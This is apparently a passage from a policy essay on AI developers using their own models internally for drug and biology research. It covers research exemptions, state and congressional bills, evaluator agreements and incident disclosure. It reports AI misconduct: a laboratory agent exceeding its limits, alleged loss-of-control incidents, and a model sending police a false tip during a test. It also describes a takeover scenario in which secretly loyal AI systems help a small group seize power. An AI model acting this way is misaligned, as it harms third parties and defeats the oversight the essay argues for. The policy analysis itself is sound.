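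Claude would have trouble qualifying for the exemption, because Anthropic developed it for many purposes and sells it. A model built only for drug design, such as IsoDDE, has a better case. Even then, a court would have to decide whether designing a drug for sale counts purely as scientific research. The Act separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either term, though the latter seems to mean research on AI products. Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled laboratory work more leniently than work to develop a product. By that comparison, early experiments on a protein might qualify, but a full drug programme might not.

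Losing the exemption would not necessarily bring strict duties. The Act's toughest rules for models apply to general-purpose models that could cause very widespread harm, and IsoDDE is much narrower.

California's and New York's laws both require large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer must review its risk assessment before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could give a new model to 20 drug researchers for six months and argue that this was still testing. Regulators receive confidential summaries that contain the company's own account of the risks but not the underlying test data, and they have no independent way to check that account.

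California protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A laboratory technician who saw an agent exceed its limits might not be covered. Both laws also target catastrophes, so a smaller accident with a robot would usually fall under ordinary workplace and laboratory rules.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three newer proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is the most clearly tied to release, because developers would need approval before releasing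 an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would reach further inside companies by placing government evaluators in them and making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. That liability could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### How a release rule can reward secrecy

A safety law that requires approval before a model's release would favour developers that compete with their customers. Suppose the regulator takes four months to decide. A developer that only sells models earns nothing from its new model during that time, but one with its own drug programmes can use the model from the first day and patent what it finds before any customer has access. It can also continue that research if the regulator refuses approval, when a developer that only sells models would have lost its product.

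Kwon and Casper warn that under such rules the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where outsiders know least about them. This effect is probably limited for general models. Anthropic earns too much from Claude to stop selling it to avoid the approval process, so a release rule is more likely to delay access than to end it. The effect could be stronger for a specialised biology model with few customers, because approval might cost more than the model would earn.

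A regulator could remove much of the incentive by applying the same safety requirements when a company starts to rely on a model for real work, wherever that happens. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does, for example whether it has access to sensitive equipment or runs with reduced safeguards. That targets the risk well, but regulators would depend on companies to report this information honestly. They could instead require a review once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier to check, but a drug-design run can use little computing power, so a threshold low enough to catch dangerous uses would also catch harmless ones.

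OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for the greatest dangers. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development for a model with "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that companies should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. These are sensible stages at which to require safety measures, but OpenAI can change its own policies, and competitors don't have to follow them.

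### Scientific knowledge and power

In their research on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues give a more detailed version of Altman's worry about concentrated power. They describe how a company could use its best model to build a better one, then use that one to build the next. If most of the improvement came from software, the company would not need many more chips, so outsiders might see no sign of the progress. The company could eventually do research, business and strategy better than any competitor or government. A small group that controlled the AI system could then gain enormous power before anyone knew enough to object.

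The most extreme possibility is a coup. Stix and colleagues draw on work that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and others did for the research group Forethought on how a few people might use AI to seize a state. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom could refuse. AI systems might replace those people and follow illegal orders, especially if someone had secretly trained them to be loyal to one person. Biology plays little direct part in this scenario, which depends more on hacking, persuasion and military technology.

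A milder concern applies more directly to drug research. One company might learn which targets matter in hundreds of diseases and which ideas had failed, and keep all of it private. Other scientists would waste years repeating its experiments, and the company would decide which patients to help first. Drug companies already keep failed projects secret, but a developer with a much better model could keep far more secret.

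Stix and colleagues expected companies to reduce outside access to their best systems for competitive reasons, but by late 2026 the evidence was mostly against this. Anthropic soon released a safeguarded version of Mythos, and OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to more organisations. Companies could still withhold their best systems, and one that pulled far ahead would be more tempted to, but so far developers' leads have been short.

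A company that develops drugs also has to reveal some of what it knows. Patents eventually make its molecules public, and human trials involve regulators, doctors and patients, so the company could not quietly turn an advantage in drug design into control over medicine. This argument is much weaker for basic biology, where a discovery about a drug target may never appear in a patent, and it does not apply to hacking or persuasion.

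Wider access also gives more people the means to cause harm. Vetted access for many independent institutions seems a reasonable compromise. It spreads knowledge among thousands of scientists with different aims while keeping out most of the people who worry biosecurity experts. Stix and colleagues also propose limiting power within the company by having one body decide on internal uses and another supervise them day to day. This would help only if the members could refuse a request from the chief executive.

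### What outsiders would need to know

Some outside scrutiny of how developers use their own models internally has begun. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and plans two public reports, one of which will cover internal deployment.

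The terms are fairly good but leave OpenAI some control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is embarrassing, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that they give evaluators less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The evaluators will mainly study how models behave in training and internal use, so their work will not show whether a biology laboratory is safe.

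OpenAI also aims to publicly disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those needing a short investigation within 12, and it allows longer for complicated ones. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they think the company is wrongly keeping an incident private. Other developers could adopt the same system, but they would need to agree on what counts as an incident. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has had 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Without a shared definition, nobody can tell whether that is worse than its competitors' record.

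A developer doing its own biology should publish which models its scientists use, how their safeguards differ from those on the versions it sells, and how long staff have each model before vetted outsiders get it. It could say how many people use models with reduced safeguards without naming them. It should also describe what its agents can do in the laboratory, which actions need human approval, and how often people or software refuse an agent's request, though a refusal rate of zero might mean either that the agent behaves perfectly or that nobody is checking its requests.

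For each incident, the developer should publish when it happened, when staff noticed it and when they told anyone affected. On July 18, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved killing, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. The police filtered it out as spam, so it did little harm. Few people would accept a ten-week delay after a mistake with biological materials, and publishing these dates would show whether the developer was getting faster at noticing and disclosing incidents.

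Developers have good reasons to keep some of this confidential, since attackers could use details of a weakness and competitors could use details of an experiment. They could give the full records to a regulator or an independent biosafety inspector and publish a summary. The inspector should be able to visit at short notice and should choose which experiments to examine, because a company will choose the ones that went well.
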